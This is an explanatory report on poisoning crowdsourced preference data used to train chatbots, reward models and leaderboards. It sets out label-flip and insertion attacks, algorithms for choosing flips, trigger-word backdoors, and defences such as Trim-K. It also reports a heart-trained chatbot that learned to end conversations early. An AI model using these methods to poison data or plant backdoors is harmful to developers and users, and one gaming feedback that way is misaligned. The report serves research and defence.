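# Manipulation of crowdsourced and public preference data, by how much the attacker knows

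## How public feedback reaches training, and what a contributor can know

Many AI systems learn in part from public feedback. Visitors to comparison websites pick the better of two chatbot answers, volunteers add examples to public datasets, and users of chat apps press a thumbs-up or a heart. Developers want this feedback because nobody has a formula for a good answer, but most people can say which of two answers they prefer. An attacker can submit dishonest feedback to try to make a model favour a product, repeat a falsehood or get worse. Security researchers have studied such manipulation since the early 2000s, first on sites that recommend films and books and later on language models. Their results depend heavily on what they assume the attacker knows, which can range from what a button looks like to the full training data.

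The feedback pipeline is the route from a person's vote, rating or click to a change in a model or a ranking. A contributor is anyone who supplies feedback, and an attacker is a contributor who tries to steer the result.

### From a click to a changed model

Meta, like OpenAI, has trained a chatbot on its users' clicks. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes each step. Users can hold a finger on a response and choose a heart, and about one response in a thousand gets one. The team took a million responses from live traffic, labeled each by whether it had a heart, and raised the share with hearts to 10%, a hundred times its natural level. They used these examples to train a small language model to estimate the probability that a response will receive a heart. This is a reward model, which learns from people's preferences to score responses so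 that the scores can guide further training.

The team then trained the chatbot itself for roughly 10,000 steps. The chatbot wrote four responses to a prompt, the reward model scored them, and the team trained the chatbot towards the one with the highest score. Two more reward models, for helpfulness and safety, scored responses to their own sets of prompts. In tests with real users, hearts rose by 9.7% for the version trained with a small weight on hearts and by 28% for the version with three times that weight.

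User feedback can also change a live model by accident. People often leave a heart as they say goodbye, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as the average message to have one. The chatbot trained with a heavy weight on hearts began to close conversations before users had finished them, and "bye" appeared in 2.8% of its responses, up from 0.72%. No attacker was involved, and no one at Meta had chosen to teach the live model this habit. A deliberate campaign could presumably influence the model in the same way, because Han and colleagues did no major filtering of the hearts data, knowingly left adversarial examples in it, and relied on the safety model to offset them. But an attacker would need many false hearts, since the training set contained 100,000 and a thousand false ones would make up only 1% of them.

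A comparison vote can affect a public leaderboard without being used for training. On a site such as Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. The operator pools the votes to compute a score for each model, then ranks the models by score on the leaderboard. If someone also saves the prompt, the two answers and the vote, they form a preference pair, which can be used to train a reward model.

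An entry in a public dataset is usually such a pair from the start. A contributor writes or labels it, a maintainer adds it to a file, and a developer who may never have heard of the contributor downloads the file and trains on it. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, list several ways an attacker could submit false preferences: signing up as an annotator on a crowd-work platform such as Mechanical Turk or Prolific, getting hired through an outsourcing firm, bribing existing annotators, or infecting a user's device with malware that submits comparisons in the user's name. They doubt that manual screening can reliably catch false preferences, because they look just like unusual but honest ones.

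All this happens late in a chatbot's development. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (NIST, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's standard vocabulary for attacks on AI, describes the usual sequence. Developers pre-train a model on raw internet text, fine-tune it on ideal answers, train a reward model on human comparisons, and finally train the chatbot to earn high scores from the reward model. The last two steps together are called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). There are far fewer comparisons than there is internet text, so the same poison count (the number of malicious examples) makes a much larger poison share (their fraction of the whole) among the comparisons than it would in the pre-training text.

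### How labels become scores

Leaderboards and reward models commonly rest on the same piece of mathematics, the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each option a score *r* and turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(*r*<sub>A</sub>) / (exp(*r*<sub>A</sub>) + exp(*r*<sub>B</sub>)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>)))

Only the gap matters. With a gap of 1, A wins 73% of the time; with a gap of 0, half the time.

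A leaderboard operator fits the formula to the recorded votes by finding the scores that make those votes most probable. Suppose there are only two models, A and B, and A has won 90 of 100 votes. The best-fitting gap between their scores is ln(90/10), or about 2.2. An attacker who reversed 20 of A's wins would shrink the gap to ln(70/30), or about 0.85, and 40 reversals would bring it to zero. An attacker who could only add votes would need 80 to force a tie, because adding a vote for B doesn't take one away from A. If the honest count were 52 to 48, three reversals would put B ahead.

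A reward model has no separate score to fit for each response. One neural network reads any prompt and response and produces a number. Developers train it by reducing a loss, which for a single preference pair is

loss = −ln P(preferred response beats the other one)

If the network currently scores two responses 2 and 1, an honest label favouring the higher-scoring response gives a loss of −ln 0.73, or 0.31, and a reversed label gives a loss of −ln 0.27, or 1.31. Training adjusts the network to reduce the loss. The strength of a label's push on the gap between the scores equals the probability the network gave to the opposite outcome, which is 0.27 for the honest label and 0.73 for the reversed one. At a gap of 3, these values are 0.05 and 0.95. At that point in training, a reversed label therefore pushes hardest on the pairs about which the network is most confident, though thousands of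 honest labels on similar pairs may be pushing the other way.

One network produces all the scores, so a label on one pair also changes the scores of similar responses. An attacker may therefore be able to promote text that appears nowhere in the training data.

Some methods don't use a reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) keeps a frozen copy of the chatbot and divides the probability that the chatbot in training assigns to a response by the probability that the copy assigns to it. The logarithm of that ratio, multiplied by a constant, replaces the score *r* in the formula above, and the loss is otherwise unchanged. A false label then affects the chatbot directly, and the developer has no separate reward model to inspect.

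KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimization) trains on single responses, each marked as approved or disapproved, instead of pairs. It uses the same logarithm as DPO and compares it with a baseline that reflects how far the chatbot as a whole has drifted from the frozen copy. Training lifts approved responses above the baseline and pushes disapproved ones below it. An attacker can therefore supply a complete training example with a single thumbs-up.

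### What attackers submit, and what they want

Poisoning means supplying training data chosen to change what a model learns. The earliest known case, according to NIST, dates from 2006 and involved software that generated signatures for detecting computer worms. The smallest change an attacker can make to preference data is a label flip, which reverses the preference in an existing pair without changing the text. The attackers Wu and colleagues studied can only flip labels. An inserted comparison gives an attacker more freedom, because they write the prompt and both responses and also choose the label.

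An attacker can use either route to plant a backdoor, a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. In the first example, from 2017, researchers put a small patch on some training images and changed their labels, and the trained classifier then misclassified any image with the patch. For a chatbot, the trigger can be a word. NIST describes one, planted through RLHF data, that makes the chatbot give forbidden answers to any question. Unlike other poisoning, a backdoor also requires someone to include the trigger in an input to the trained model.

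Attackers have different goals. Some want to promote or demote a target, such as a product, a viewpoint or a chatbot on a leaderboard. Wu and colleagues formalise this as choosing which preference labels to flip to maximise the probability that the reward model scores the target at least as high as a randomly drawn alternative, or to minimise that probability for a demotion. Other attackers want to implant a behaviour, with or without a trigger. Others want to degrade quality, which NIST classes as an attack on availability.

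Of these aims, general degradation is the easiest for a developer to notice. NIST observes that it usually shows up in standard accuracy measures, and that causing it by flipping labels may require altering a large share of the data. An attack with a narrow aim can leave average accuracy almost unchanged, so Wu and colleagues measure an attack's stealth by how little it lowers the reward model's overall accuracy.

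### A scale of knowledge

The table grades attackers by what they know. The scale is original to this report, and the right-hand column gives the closest common term, as NIST defines it.

| Level | What the attacker knows | Who might be in this position | Usual term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Only the interface | A user who sees a thumbs-up button and has no idea where the clicks go | Black-box |
| 1 | That feedback trains the model, and roughly how | A user who has read the developer's announcement | Black-box |
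| 2 | Also part of the data, or public scores computed from it | A voter who can look at the leaderboard | Grey-box |
| 3 | The whole dataset | Anyone, if the developer trains on a published dataset | Grey-box |
| 4 | Also the training method and model design | An insider, or a researcher who attacks a copy of their own | White-box |

The lower levels match NIST's categories only loosely. NIST defines a black-box attacker as one who may be able to query the model but knows nothing else about how it was made, which strictly describes only level 0. Level 1 still belongs in this category, because an attacker who vaguely knows that clicks feed into training can't see the data or the model. NIST considers black-box attacks the most practical kind, and justifies studying white-box attacks because they test a system against the worst case.

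A single scale also ranks kinds of knowledge that have no natural order. Someone who downloads an open-weight model knows its full design but may know nothing about the preferences behind it. They are a grey-box attacker in NIST's terms, but they fit no level on this scale. Wu and colleagues avoid this problem by grading knowledge of the data and knowledge of the model separately. Their attacker who knows the whole dataset but not the architecture is at level 3, and the one who knows both is close to level 4. The second attacker still does not know the random numbers from which training starts, so even the top of the scale does not let an attacker predict the trained model exactly.

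### Knowledge, access and budget

Anyone can read a published preference dataset, but most readers can't change it. Knowledge is therefore separate from access, which is what a contributor may submit: a label only, a prompt and a label, or a whole comparison. Budget is how many contributions the attacker can make or how many accounts they can control. Wu and colleagues define it as a maximum number of label flips and tie it to practical limits, such as the number of fake accounts a site will let through or the money available for bribes.

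Experiments do not always separate what an attacker knows from what the attacker can modify. In Wu and colleagues' limited-knowledge setting, the attacker sees only a subset of the data and can modify only that subset. If the attack weakens as the subset shrinks, this may be due partly to the attacker's lost knowledge, but also to the best labels to flip falling outside the subset.

An older experiment, in Lam and Riedl's *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit* (2004), separates them well. They used about a million ratings from MovieLens, a film recommendation site. One of the algorithms they attacked predicts how much a user will like a film from the ratings of the 20 users with the most similar taste. They added fake users who gave top ratings to the films they wanted to push and plausible ratings to everything else, to resemble as many real users as possible. They drew the plausible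 ratings for some fake users from around the average for the whole site, and for the rest from around each film's own average, which many sites display. The table shows how much the attack raised the predicted ratings of the pushed films, in points on a scale of one to five.

| Fake users | Attacker knows the site-wide average | Attacker knows each film's average |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.50 | 1.03 |
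| 50 | 0.67 | 1.19 |
| 100 | 0.83 | 1.30 |

Every attacker in the table can open accounts and rate any film. Attackers in the same row differ only in knowledge, and those in the same column differ only in budget. Twenty-five informed fake accounts had a larger effect than a hundred uninformed ones, so in this case knowing a set of public averages helped more than having four times as many accounts. The weakest and strongest results, 0.50 and 1.30, come from attackers who differ in both knowledge and budget, so those two figures alone would not show which made the difference.

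The attacker's access did not vary, but it would have mattered too. The algorithm discounts the similarity between two users who have rated few films in common. Lam and Riedl had their fake users rate the entire catalogue because an earlier attack with shorter profiles had worked poorly against this kind of discount. A site that let new accounts rate only a handful of films would probably have weakened the attacks in both columns of the table, even if it hid none of the averages.

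The value of a piece of knowledge depends on the algorithm and on which outcome the attacker cares about. Lam and Riedl also attacked an algorithm that compares films with one another instead of comparing users. With a hundred fake users, the informed attack again raised predicted ratings more, by 0.47 points against 0.07 for the uninformed attack. But the uninformed attack did better at getting the pushed films into users' top 40 recommendations. It raised their appearances by 229%, compared with 117% for the informed attack, though both started from a low base of about one pushed film for every four users. An uninformed attempt to bury films under this algorithm more than quadrupled their appearances.

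### Fake ratings and the origins of the question

The practice of grading attacks by the attacker's knowledge comes from this work on recommender systems. Lam and Riedl listed required knowledge, intent and cost as separate properties of an attack, and counted the effort of gathering information as part of the cost. In *Identifying Attack Models for Secure Recommendation*, Burke, Mobasher and colleagues (2005) ranked the known attacks by the data they require. The perfect-knowledge attack ranked highest. Its fake profiles reproduce the distribution of the real ones in every respect except their bias towards the target, which they thought a real attacker was unlikely to manage. Attacks that use each item's average rating, and those that use only the overall average, ranked below it.

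Later the same year, the group's *Effective Attack Models for Shilling Item-Based Collaborative Filtering Systems* (Mobasher, Burke and colleagues, 2005) distinguished the effort of learning about the system and its users ("knowledge cost") from the effort of entering the profiles ("execution cost"), and looked for attacks that needed little of either. One gives top marks to the target and to current bestsellers, which anybody can name. Another picks an audience, such as readers who love Harry Potter, and rates the target together with books that this audience is known to like. Neither needs any data from the site, and the second worked against the film-to-film kind of algorithm that had held up better in Lam and Riedl's tests. O'Mahony and colleagues (2005), in *Recommender Systems*, also found that attacks could succeed with very little knowledge of the domain. *Toward Trustworthy Recommender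 Systems* (2007), an extensive set of simulations by Mobasher's group, found both families of algorithm highly vulnerable to some attack, while hybrids that also used information about the items themselves appeared more robust.

The number of fake accounts or ratings an attacker can add depends on money as much as on software. Williams (2006), in *Profile Injection Attack Detection for Securing Collaborative Recommender Systems*, noted that sites can make fake accounts more expensive with registration checks. The paper also noted that attackers can get past these checks with cheap outsourced labour, and that the checks deter honest users. The survey *Manipulating Recommender Systems* (2024) still uses crowd workers paid a small fee per fraudulent rating as its main example of poisoning.

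Recommender systems are only partly comparable to language models, because an attack on a personalised recommender may reach fewer users. In *Attacking recommender systems*, the engineer Greg Linden (2007) pointed out that fake profiles in a personalised recommender reach only users with similar tastes, whereas spam on a site that shows everyone the same list of top articles can reach the whole audience. A chatbot leaderboard also shows everyone the same list, and a chatbot trained on pooled feedback serves the same weights to all its users. By Linden's reasoning, the incentive to manipulate either one should be greater than it was for film recommendations.

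## Mathematical results on how many labels an attacker must change

Most proofs about poisoned preferences concern an attacker at level 4, who knows all the data, the training method and the model design. An attacker who knows less can't do better with the same access and budget, so if the level 4 attacker must flip at least 100 labels, the others must too. A proof that 100 flips are enough is less general, because it applies only to attackers who can work out which 100 labels to flip.

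### The effect of one flip

The proofs also rely on simplified models, usually log-linear ones. In a log-linear model, each response to a prompt has a fixed list of numbers, called features, and training only sets the weight of each feature. The probability of a response is proportional to exp(*θ* · *ψ*), where *ψ* is the list of features, *θ* is the list of weights, and *θ* · *ψ* is the sum of each feature multiplied by its weight.

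For a preference pair, let *d* be the features of the preferred response minus those of the other one. Under DPO, the gap between the two scores, or margin, is

*z* = *β*(*θ* − *θ*<sub>ref</sub>) · *d*

where *θ*<sub>ref</sub> holds the weights of the frozen copy and *β* is DPO's constant. The loss is −ln s(*z*), where s(*z*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*z*)). Flipping the label swaps the two responses, which turns *z* into −*z*. The loss therefore changes by

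−ln s(−*z*) + ln s(*z*) = ln(s(*z*) / s(−*z*)) = ln(exp(*z*)) = *z*

Flipping a label adds exactly *z* to the loss. Training follows the gradient of the loss, which gives the direction and strength of the push on each weight. Because *z* is linear in the weights, its gradient is *βd* for any weights. The strengths of an honest push and a reversed one, such as the 0.27 and 0.73 in the earlier example, therefore always add to 1.

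*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) builds an attack on this identity. Training stops at the weights where all the pushes cancel out. The attacker picks target weights, calculates the total push that the honest data would exert there, and looks for pairs whose *βd* vectors add up to that push, so that flipping them cancels it. The attacker can test a set of flips without retraining the model. The training loss in this analysis includes a penalty for moving away from the reference weights, which gives it a single lowest point, so training ends at the target wherever it starts.

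### An example with five pairs

Suppose that each response has two features, length and politeness, that *β* is 1, and that the honest dataset contains five pairs. For each pair, the table gives the preferred response's features minus the other's.

| Pair | Length | Politeness |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 2 |
| C | 2 | −1 |
| D | 1 | 1 |
| E | 1 | 1 |

The differences add up to (8, 4), so training on the honest labels makes the model favour long answers and, less strongly, polite ones. The attacker wants training to leave the model at the reference weights. At those weights every margin is zero and each label pushes the weights by half its pair's difference, so the total push is (4, 2). To cancel it, the attacker must flip pairs whose differences add up to (4, 2), such as A and D. Once both are flipped, the five differences add up to zero. No single pair has a difference of (4,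 2), so two flips is the minimum. Flipping B, C and D would also work, but that takes three flips.

An attacker cannot reach some targets by flipping labels. For example, no set of flips would produce a shift of (0, 3), because the preferred answer is longer in every pair, so any flip also causes a shift against length.

Five pairs have only 32 possible sets of flips, few enough to check by hand, but fifty have more than a quadrillion. The general problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case quickly.

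### Finding the flips, or ruling them out

Yang and colleagues offer two algorithms. The faster one, Binary Matching Pursuit Attack (BMP-A), repeatedly picks the pair whose vector lines up best with the shift still needed, and subtracts it. In the example, it picks A, then D or E, then stops. Simpler attacks rank pairs by their distance from the target. The slower algorithm, Binary-Aware Lattice Attack (BAL-A), searches through whole-number combinations of the vectors, with a penalty for using a pair twice or using too many pairs. If the penalty is too high, BAL-A chooses too few flips even when an exact solution exists, and the paper proves that no single setting works for every dataset.

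BMP-A has a guarantee that depends on the vectors' coherence, a measure of how similar their directions are. Coherence is the largest absolute cosine between any two vectors, so it is 0 if they are all at right angles and 1 if two lie along the same line. If the vectors have equal lengths and a solution with *K* flips exists, BMP-A is certain to find it when coherence is below 1/(2*K* − 1). For an artificial set of 200 vectors with a coherence of 0.197, the guarantee covers up to three flips. For 401 random pairs from Stanford Human Preferences, a dataset of Reddit preferences, coherence was 0.807 and the guarantee covered one flip. BMP-A often does better than its guarantee in practice. In the example, D and E are identical, so coherence is 1 and the guarantee doesn't apply, but BMP-A still finds the answer.

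To test both algorithms on real data, the team chose seven of 50 Stanford pairs to flip, calculated the shift those flips would cause, and gave the algorithms only the shift. Both found all seven pairs, BAL-A in 0.69 seconds and BMP-A in 0.00014 seconds. The flips moved the trained model away from the honest one by about 19 times the distance that remained between the attacked models and their targets in related runs. But these tests used only targets constructed to be reachable, so they don't show how often attackers could reach a target of their own choosing. In some runs the algorithms picked wrong pairs with little effect on the trained model, so quite different sets of flips can evidently produce nearly the same model, at least on datasets this small.

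The same geometry gives lower bounds on the number of flips. If features have length at most 1, each *βd* vector has length at most 2*β*, so the number of flips must be at least the length of the required shift divided by 2*β*. In the example, where features are larger, the required shift has length 4.47 and the longest *βd* vector has length 3.16, so the attacker needs at least two flips.

A sharper bound takes direction into account. If the longest vector has length *B* and coherence is *μ*, then *K* flips can produce a shift no longer than

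*B* × √(*K* + *μK*(*K* − 1))

A hundred flips can reach a distance of 100*B* if all the vectors are parallel, at most about 46*B* if coherence is 0.2, and 10*B* if the vectors are all at right angles. A developer can use the formula to certify that no attacker with *K* flips could hit a given target exactly. Each certificate covers one target, and the lack of a certificate doesn't prove that an attack exists.

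### Getting the same model from fewer flips

Six months earlier, Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, had studied the minimum number of flips needed to poison a reward model with fixed features. They observed that the labels affect such a model only through one total per feature. Llama-2-7b, a language model from Meta, supplies 4,096 features, while HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, has 160,800 pairs. Vast numbers of labelings therefore produce the same totals and the same reward model. An attacker whose plan uses more flips than necessary can search for the labeling that produces the same totals with the fewest flips. In the example, someone planning to flip B, C and D would flip A and D instead.

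If the attacker can flip fractions of a label, the search is a linear programme, which computers can solve efficiently. A fractional flip is possible when several people label each pair, because the attacker can reverse only some of their labels. With five annotators per pair, flipping A and D completely takes ten labels, but reversing all five on A, three on B and one on C has the same effect and takes nine. With a single annotator per pair, the attacker has to round each fraction to a whole flip and loses some accuracy.

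Kusaka and colleagues also give lower and upper bounds on the minimum number of flips. For the lower bound, they write the attacker's plan as a list, with a 1 for every flipped pair and a 0 for every other pair, and remove the part of the list that has no effect on the model. The minimum is at least the sum of the squares of the remaining entries, divided by the largest of them. In the example, this gives 1.44 flips, while the true minimum is 1.8 if fractional flips are allowed and 2 if they are not. The upper bound never exceeds the number of flips in the original plan. In tests on synthetic data, the smallest number of flips found fell between the lower bound and a simplified upper bound three to four times as large.

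A model with more features is harder to attack in this setting, because the attacker has more totals to match. Savings in label changes appeared in the synthetic tests once there were about five times as many pairs as features.

The team then tried the method on whole language models trained with DPO. They started from RLHFPoison, an existing attack that flips 5% of the labels to make a model write longer answers. The method did not reduce the number of flips needed on a dataset of 3,820 pairs, but it reduced it by 8% to 13% on PKU-SafeRLHF, which has 73,907 pairs, and by 20% to 30% on HH-RLHF. The table gives the results on HH-RLHF, with answer length measured against a model trained on the original labels.

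| Model | Added length, original attack | Added length, cheaper attack | Flips saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 55% | 27% | 30% |
| Llama-2-7b | 108% | 87% | 30% |
| Llama-2-13b | 163% | 127% | 20% |

On this dataset, the less demanding attack had a weaker effect on every model and half the effect on the smallest. On PKU-SafeRLHF, its effect was about the same as the other attack's for two of the models and stronger for the third.

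### Adding comparisons

An attacker who can insert comparisons isn't limited to the pairs that already exist. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) assumes that this attacker has full knowledge and can write responses with any features. The attacker wants to bring the whole policy, meaning the probability of every response to every prompt, within a small distance of a target.

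Flipping a label has the same effect whatever the model's weights, but an inserted comparison has less effect as the model's predictions come to match its label. If the target model gives the inserted pair a margin of *x*, the pair contributes *x* / (1 + exp(*x*)) towards keeping the model at the target. This contribution is small when *x* is small, because the two responses hardly differ, and when *x* is large, because the model already predicts the label. It is largest at a margin of about 1.28, where it is 0.278.

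Suppose first that there is no honest data. Only the training penalty on large weights then works against someone attacking a reward model, who needs about *λ*‖*w*‖² / 0.278 comparisons, where *λ* is the strength of the penalty and ‖*w*‖ is the Euclidean norm of the vector of target weights. If *λ*‖*w*‖² is 10, the attacker needs about 36 comparisons, which can all be copies of one. A developer who removes duplicates would catch the copies, so a real attacker would have to vary the text.

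Honest comparisons add resistance. For RLHF with a penalty for leaving the reference policy, one of the theorems guarantees success with

(*λ*‖*w*‖² + 2*n*‖*w*‖) / 0.278

comparisons, where *n* is the number of honest ones and each comparison concerns a single reply. If ‖*w*‖ is 1 and *n* is large, the attacker adds about seven malicious comparisons for every honest one. The formula assumes that every honest pair resists as hard as it possibly could, so a much smaller number might do. Yang and colleagues cite the paper as showing that an attacker needs a number of insertions proportional to the size of the dataset. The theorem proves only that such a number is enough.

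Nika and colleagues do prove a lower bound for DPO. Leaving aside the small tolerance around the target, the attacker needs at least

*λD*² / 0.278 − *n*

insertions, where *D* is the distance between the target weights and the reference weights. The first term is the cost with no honest data. The second allows for the possibility that the honest comparisons happen to help. As the dataset grows the bound falls, and eventually it drops below zero and says nothing. With 160,000 honest pairs, this happens for any target closer than 211 if *λ* is 1, and for any target closer than 21 if *λ* is 100. The bound is therefore no evidence that large datasets are hard to poison.

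Their comparison of the two training methods has the same weakness. They divide the lower bound for DPO by the upper bound for RLHF and find that the ratio grows with *D*, so DPO resists better relative to RLHF as the target gets further from the reference policy. They argue that attackers' targets are usually far from that policy. But when the dataset is large and the penalty is weak, the ratio is negative and the comparison is uninformative.

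### Controlling a whole policy or promoting one answer

Attacks on real models have often needed only a small share of malicious data, such as 5% in RLHFPoison. This is compatible with a proof that an attacker may need a great deal, because Nika and colleagues' theorems cover attackers who want to determine the whole policy, while most experiments aim to change one thing about it.

In the five-pair example, resetting both weights took two flips, but an attacker who only wants the model to prefer one particular answer, and doesn't care what else changes, can succeed with one. Suppose that answer is 2 units shorter and 3 units more polite than its rival. If the penalty is strong enough to keep the weights small, they are roughly proportional to the sum of the differences. With honest labels that sum is (8, 4), and the answer trails its rival by 4 (−2 × 8 + 3 × 4 = −4). Flipping A alone changes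 the sum to (2, 2), and the answer leads by 2. With thousands of features, setting every weight to a chosen value means satisfying thousands of equations, while promoting one answer over another still means satisfying a single inequality.

Honest data also limits manipulation only for features that appear in it. Consider a feature that is zero in every honest pair, such as one that registers harmful answers to prompts containing a secret trigger word. Honest labels have no effect on its weight, so the formula for an empty dataset applies. With *λ* at 1, an attacker needs to insert 33 comparisons to give that feature a weight of 3, which is enough for a 95% preference between responses that differ by one unit of it. The number is the same whether the dataset has a thousand honest pairs or a million, as long as the developer doesn't raise *λ* as the dataset grows. In this simplified model,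 planting a backdoor therefore depends on the number of poisoned comparisons, not their share of the dataset. An attacker who can only flip labels can't plant this backdoor, because no existing pair contains the feature.

### Defences and what they assume

Defenders can also use the flip identity. The size of a pair's possible effect, *β*‖*d*‖, is the same whichever response is labelled as preferred, so a developer can calculate it from data that may already be corrupted. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) uses it in two defences against an attacker who can flip up to *K* labels. Neither defence tries to identify the false labels. Trim-K deletes the *K* pairs with the largest possible effect before training. Soft-Trim-K keeps those pairs but reduces their weight, reducing it most for those with the largest possible effect.

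The guarantee holds for any choice of up to *K* flips, and the defender doesn't need to know which labels were flipped or what the target is. It limits how much the total push on the weights can differ from what standard DPO would produce on clean data. For Trim-K, the limit has two parts. One is the distortion from deleting honest pairs, and the other is *Kδ* / (*N* − *K*) for flips that survive trimming, where *N* is the number of pairs and *δ* is the largest possible effect of any pair kept. Dividing the limit by the curvature of the loss gives a cap on how far the final weights can move. If the loss is nearly flat, the cap can be too large to be useful. The proof requires a log-linear model, weights that stay within a bounded region during training, and a *K* at least as large as the true number of flips.

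In the main experiment, the team flipped the labels on 48,000 of 160,000 Stanford pairs (30%). They call this a severe stress test, not an estimate of real attacks. The table shows how far each model's choices among 100 candidate answers diverged from those of a model trained on clean data, measured by KL divergence, where zero means no difference.

| Flipped labels | No defence | Trim-K | Soft-Trim-K |
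|---|---|---|---|
| None, but the defender assumes 48,000 | 0 | 0.018 | 0.007 |
| 48,000 at random | 0.041 | 0.039 | 0.037 |
| The 48,000 with the largest possible effect | 0.155 | 0.018 | 0.064 |

The undefended column shows how much knowledge helps an attacker with a fixed budget. An attacker who knows the features and flips the most influential pairs does nearly four times as much damage as one who flips pairs at random. Trim-K removes exactly those influential pairs, so the only remaining damage comes from losing them.

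Trimming alone doesn't stop a targeted attacker. When the 48,000 flips were chosen with BMP-A, the undefended model ended up 30.7 away from the honest weights and the trimmed model 32.3, which is slightly worse. A penalty for moving away from the reference weights helped, and combining it with trimming cut the distance to 21.2. But under random flips, the same penalty more than doubled the divergence, from about 0.04 to 0.09, so it isn't a safe precaution for a defender who doesn't know which attack to expect.

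Earlier methods for robust DPO assume that nobody is choosing the false labels. Yang and colleagues describe four and compare their own defences with them. One is rDPO, from Chowdhury and colleagues, which assumes that chance flips each label independently with a known probability *ε*, below one half. It replaces the loss with

((1 − *ε*) × loss(*z*) − *ε* × loss(−*z*)) / (1 − 2*ε*)

This equals the loss on clean labels when averaged over random flips. By the identity above, loss(−*z*) is loss(*z*) + *z*, so the corrected loss is loss(*z*) − *εz* / (1 − 2*ε*). rDPO therefore gives every recorded label a constant extra push of strength *ε* / (1 − 2*ε*), which is 0.75 when *ε* is 0.3. This push restores the honest signal that random errors dilute, but it also strengthens false labels that an attacker has concentrated in one direction.

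Dr. DPO reduces the weight of pairs with a high loss, on the assumption that they are probably mislabeled. A successful attack can turn this against honest pairs, because once the model has learned the false labels, the honest pairs that contradict them have a high loss. The other two methods, WDPO and KLDPO, guard against a change in the population whose preferences the model will serve. They train for the worst case among populations similar to the one in the data. KLDPO does this by raising the weight of high-loss pairs, the opposite of Dr. DPO. Neither WDPO nor KLDPO offers a guarantee against a set number of label flips chosen by an adversary.

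### Where the assumptions fail

Fine-tuning a language model changes its features, which are its internal description of each response. A flip still adds exactly *z* to the loss, but *z* is no longer linear in the weights, so the push from the flip changes during training. Yang and colleagues show that an attacker could still calculate every pair's vector at the target weights. But even if the vectors cancelled the honest push there, the target would be only one of many places where training might stop. In RLHF, the identity holds for a linear reward model, but the chatbot is trained afterwards, and that training may amplify or dampen the change.

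Changing features could also reduce the number of labels an attacker must change. In the worst case that Kusaka and colleagues consider, the features adapt so completely that the attacker has only one total to match instead of thousands. They regard this as too pessimistic, since training would have to settle on exactly the right features. Their tests on whole language models are better evidence. They chose which labels to flip as if the features were fixed, then trained the models in full, and the answers still got longer. The linear theory is evidently accurate enough to guide an attack on a real model, although it can't guarantee the result.

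The proofs also assume that the attacker sees the finished dataset. A contributor to a live service must submit labels before other people submit theirs, and doesn't know which labels the developer will filter out. If a sixth pair with a difference of (2, 0) were added to the example after the attacker had flipped A and D, the model would learn to favour long answers after all. The proofs fit services that keep collecting feedback even less well, because the updated model writes the responses that people rate next.

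Yang and colleagues' attack starts from a complete list of target weights. A real attacker is more likely to start from a goal, such as having a chatbot recommend a certain product, that many settings of the weights would achieve. The attacker can then aim for whichever setting requires changing the fewest labels. To rule out the goal, a developer would have to rule out all of these settings, because a certificate that rules out one doesn't rule out the others.

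## Experiments that flip labels in a preference dataset

The proofs above describe simplified models, so experiments are needed to test whether label flips work on ordinary neural networks. Wu and colleagues published the broadest early set of these experiments in 2024. Their attacker can flip labels but can't edit the options that annotators compare.

### Choosing which labels to flip

The attacker wants the reward model to score one target above its rivals (promotion) or below them (demotion). A company might promote its own product, or someone might want to stop a chatbot from giving useful information about vaccines. To make the test hard, Wu and colleagues promoted the option that an honestly trained reward model scored lowest and demoted the one it scored highest. They measured success as the share of other options that the target then outscored (promotion) or scored below (demotion).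 Without an attack, this share would be close to zero.

The simpler of their two methods is the rank-by-distance attack. To promote a target, the attacker finds the losing options most similar to it and relabels them as winners until the budget runs out. The reward model then learns that options of this kind win. To demote a target, the attacker relabels the most similar winning options as losers. The attacker can measure similarity by comparing the options themselves, a trained model's internal representations of them, or the scores they get from a reward model trained on clean data. Comparing the options themselves requires no knowledge of the reward model.

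The gradient-based attack estimates how much each label affects the target's score. The attacker trains a copy of the reward model and calculates how its weights would shift if a label changed slightly. They then calculate how much that shift would raise the target's score relative to the average. Real labels can't change slightly, so the method treats them as continuous numbers during the calculation, then flips the ones with the largest estimated effects. The attacker doesn't know the developer's random starting point, so they repeat the calculation from several starting points and average the results.

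This calculation inverts a matrix with a row and a column for every weight, which is impractical for a model with billions of weights. Even on a small model that scored Atari games, a standard shortcut took about 12 hours per attack. Compressing each option to 20 numbers and attacking a small substitute network worked better.

### Results in four domains

Wu and colleagues attacked reward models for chatbot safety, Amazon product reviews, simulated robots and Atari games. In the robot and game tasks, each option is a short recording of movement or play, and the honest label comes from the simulator's score.

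| Task | Labels flipped | Success of the best promotion attack |
|---|---|---|
| Safety of chatbot answers | 0.3% | About 100% |
| Amazon reviews | 1% | 60–70% |
| Amazon reviews | 5% | 100% |
| Hopper, a one-legged robot | 5% | Over 60% |
| Hopper | 10% | About 90% |
| Reacher (a robot arm) and Walker2D (a two-legged robot) | 10% | Just over 50% |
| Atari games | 5% | Nearly 50% |

These percentages exaggerate the differences between tasks, because the datasets vary in size. The safety dataset has about 30,000 pairs, so 0.3% is about 90 labels. The Hopper dataset has 1,250 pairs, so 5% is about 63 labels. The chatbot attack therefore did not clearly require fewer flipped labels than the robot one. In the robot tasks, demotion was somewhat easier than promotion, and in Hopper it succeeded almost completely with 1% of labels flipped, or about a dozen.

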